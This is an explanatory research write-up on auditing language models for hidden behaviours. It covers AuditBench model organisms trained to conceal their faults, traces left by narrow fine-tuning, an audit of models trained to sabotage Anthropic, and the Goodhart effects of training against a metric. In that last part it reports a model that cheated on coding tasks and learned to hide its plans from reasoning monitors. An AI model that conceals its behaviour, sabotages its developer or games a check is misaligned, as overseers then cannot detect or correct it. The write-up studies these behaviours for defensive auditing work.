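The KTO column is close to a held-out test, because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the tools on 12 models that all had SFT concealment. The two losses could be due to chance, since each comparison uses 224 investigations without a tool, which gives a standard error of up to 3 points. But there is no sign of the gain in the first cell.

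The white-box tools no longer helped against the KTO-trained models, although these were only slightly harder to investigate by chatting. The published averages imply that the agent without tools succeeded about 34% of the time against them and about 37% against SFT-trained models, so greater difficulty alone does not explain why the tools stopped helping.

The best tool overall failed to carry over in a different way, working much less well on models trained on conversations than on models trained on documents. It generates many pieces of raw text and has the model continue them, without the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations of document-trained models whose concealment training used SFT and 82.6% of those where it used KTO, so the type of concealment training made little difference. The tool's overall success rate of 58.0% implies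 a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. It probably works so well on the document-trained models because it has them produce the kind of text they were trained on, as we would expect if the training-trace objection is right.

Among the models with conversation training and KTO, nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

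An average over behaviours can also hide differences. When the agent could read Petri's results, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. But its successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, and fell from 60 to 37 of 64 for models that care strongly about animal welfare. These figures also depend on the agent, which does not always use a tool well. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of text completion, the agent never used it.

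The first set of AuditBench models also carried an accidental trace of their training method. Some of the models trained with KTO did not stop at the end of an answer and went on to write the user's next message. The researchers found this in 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts, all but five of which came from KTO models. A score that counted such messages would have detected KTO training very well without measuring hidden behaviour. The cause was an error in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

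A model may also lack the behaviour it was meant to learn. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Under criteria set in advance, a model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Seven of the 13 passed, so an auditing tool that finds nothing in one of the other six has not necessarily failed.

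### How realistic model organisms are

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, compares model organisms to mice in which medical researchers induce a disease. Their main advantage is that the builder knows what the fault is. Researchers can also study a fault before it appears in more advanced systems, and outsiders can build model organisms to check a company's internal safety methods.

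The test can be blind because the builder knows the answer and the investigators don't. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, and three found the objective.

The main charge against model organisms is that they may be easier to expose than a model that developed the same fault by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), using 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. Their method works as follows:

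1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Subtract the original model's internal activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. For the cake model, this produces words about cooking and text that resembles a baking manual.

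An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. The best agent without the results did so for 39% after up to 50 exchanges. Naming the general topic was often enough to count as success. Under a stricter standard that required details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

The trace seems to come from the narrowness of the training data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even with only one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones. But the added text could also weaken the implanted belief, most clearly in a small Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

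These results weaken some conclusions drawn from model organisms more than others. If a tool misses a strong, confirmed fault that leaves an obvious trace, we have little reason to trust it on subtler faults. But if it finds the fault, it may have detected only the trace. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a target is trivially easy to expose, a method's success reflects the target's weakness rather than its own strength.

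AuditBench varied the training method, which partly addresses whether findings carry over to other models. But all its models still come from narrow fine-tuning, and its main results use a single base model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Researchers can also address this problem by claiming less. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the researchers conclude only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. This conclusion depends less than a broader one would on how closely the trained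 saboteurs resemble models that develop such a fault naturally, although an open saboteur produced by ordinary training might still behave differently.

### Transfer to another threat model

A metric that works for every training method can also fail when the attacker changes. Image classifiers that are robust to perturbations bounded in one norm may be fragile to those bounded in another, and the gap between threat models can be wider for language models. As the *Singapore Consensus* points out, developers who publish a model's weights have to defend against tampering as well as prompt attacks, but a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data can often undo current tamper defences.

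How much does success under one threat model reveal about another? Let r be the metric's correlation with robustness to prompt attacks, and s the correlation across models between robustness to prompt attacks and robustness to tampering. The metric's correlation with robustness to tampering must then lie in the range

$$rs\ \pm\ \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

With r = 0.8 and s = 0.6, the range is 0.48 ± 0.48, or 0 to 0.96. The metric might be excellent or useless for predicting robustness to tampering, even though it works well for prompt attacks and the two kinds of robustness usually go together. Only a reference measurement that includes tampering can show which is true.

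### Training against the metric

Developers who know that others will judge their models by a metric have a reason to raise the score in whatever way takes the least effort. In the six-model example, the developer of B3 could raise the score from 5.5 to 8.0 by switching to method A and releasing A3, but robust accuracy would fall from 55% to 40%.

Using a metric only to choose among finished models does less damage. Suppose a score is the sum of robustness and an unrelated trace, both normally distributed with the same variance. The score's correlation with robustness is then 0.71. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 models, that model's robustness will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 if the developer picked by robustness itself and 0 if the developer picked at random.

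Training on the score is riskier because it can change the trace without changing robustness. AuditBench's concealment training, for example, would have misled an evaluator who measured hidden behaviour by how often a model confesses to it. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before concealment training and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%. By this measure the models had improved greatly, yet all of them still showed their hidden behaviours more often than the original Llama.

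The same thing can happen when nobody intends to teach concealment. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote openly in its reasoning that it planned to. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. Until then, monitoring its reasoning had been a useful way to detect cheating.

A measure can still be valid after a model is trained against it. In adversarial training, for example, the measure is an attack. Training usually works with multi-step PGD but can end in catastrophic overfitting with FGSM, because a network that is not robust can learn to resist FGSM much more easily than PGD.

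To test how easily a metric can be gamed, an evaluator can train a fragile model directly to raise its score, then repeat the reference measurement of robustness. If the score rises and robustness does not, the metric may still be useful for comparing models whose developers never trained on it, but it should not become a target. Withholding an evaluation's details from developers also gives some protection, and the *Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers not know exactly which tests an outside auditor runs.
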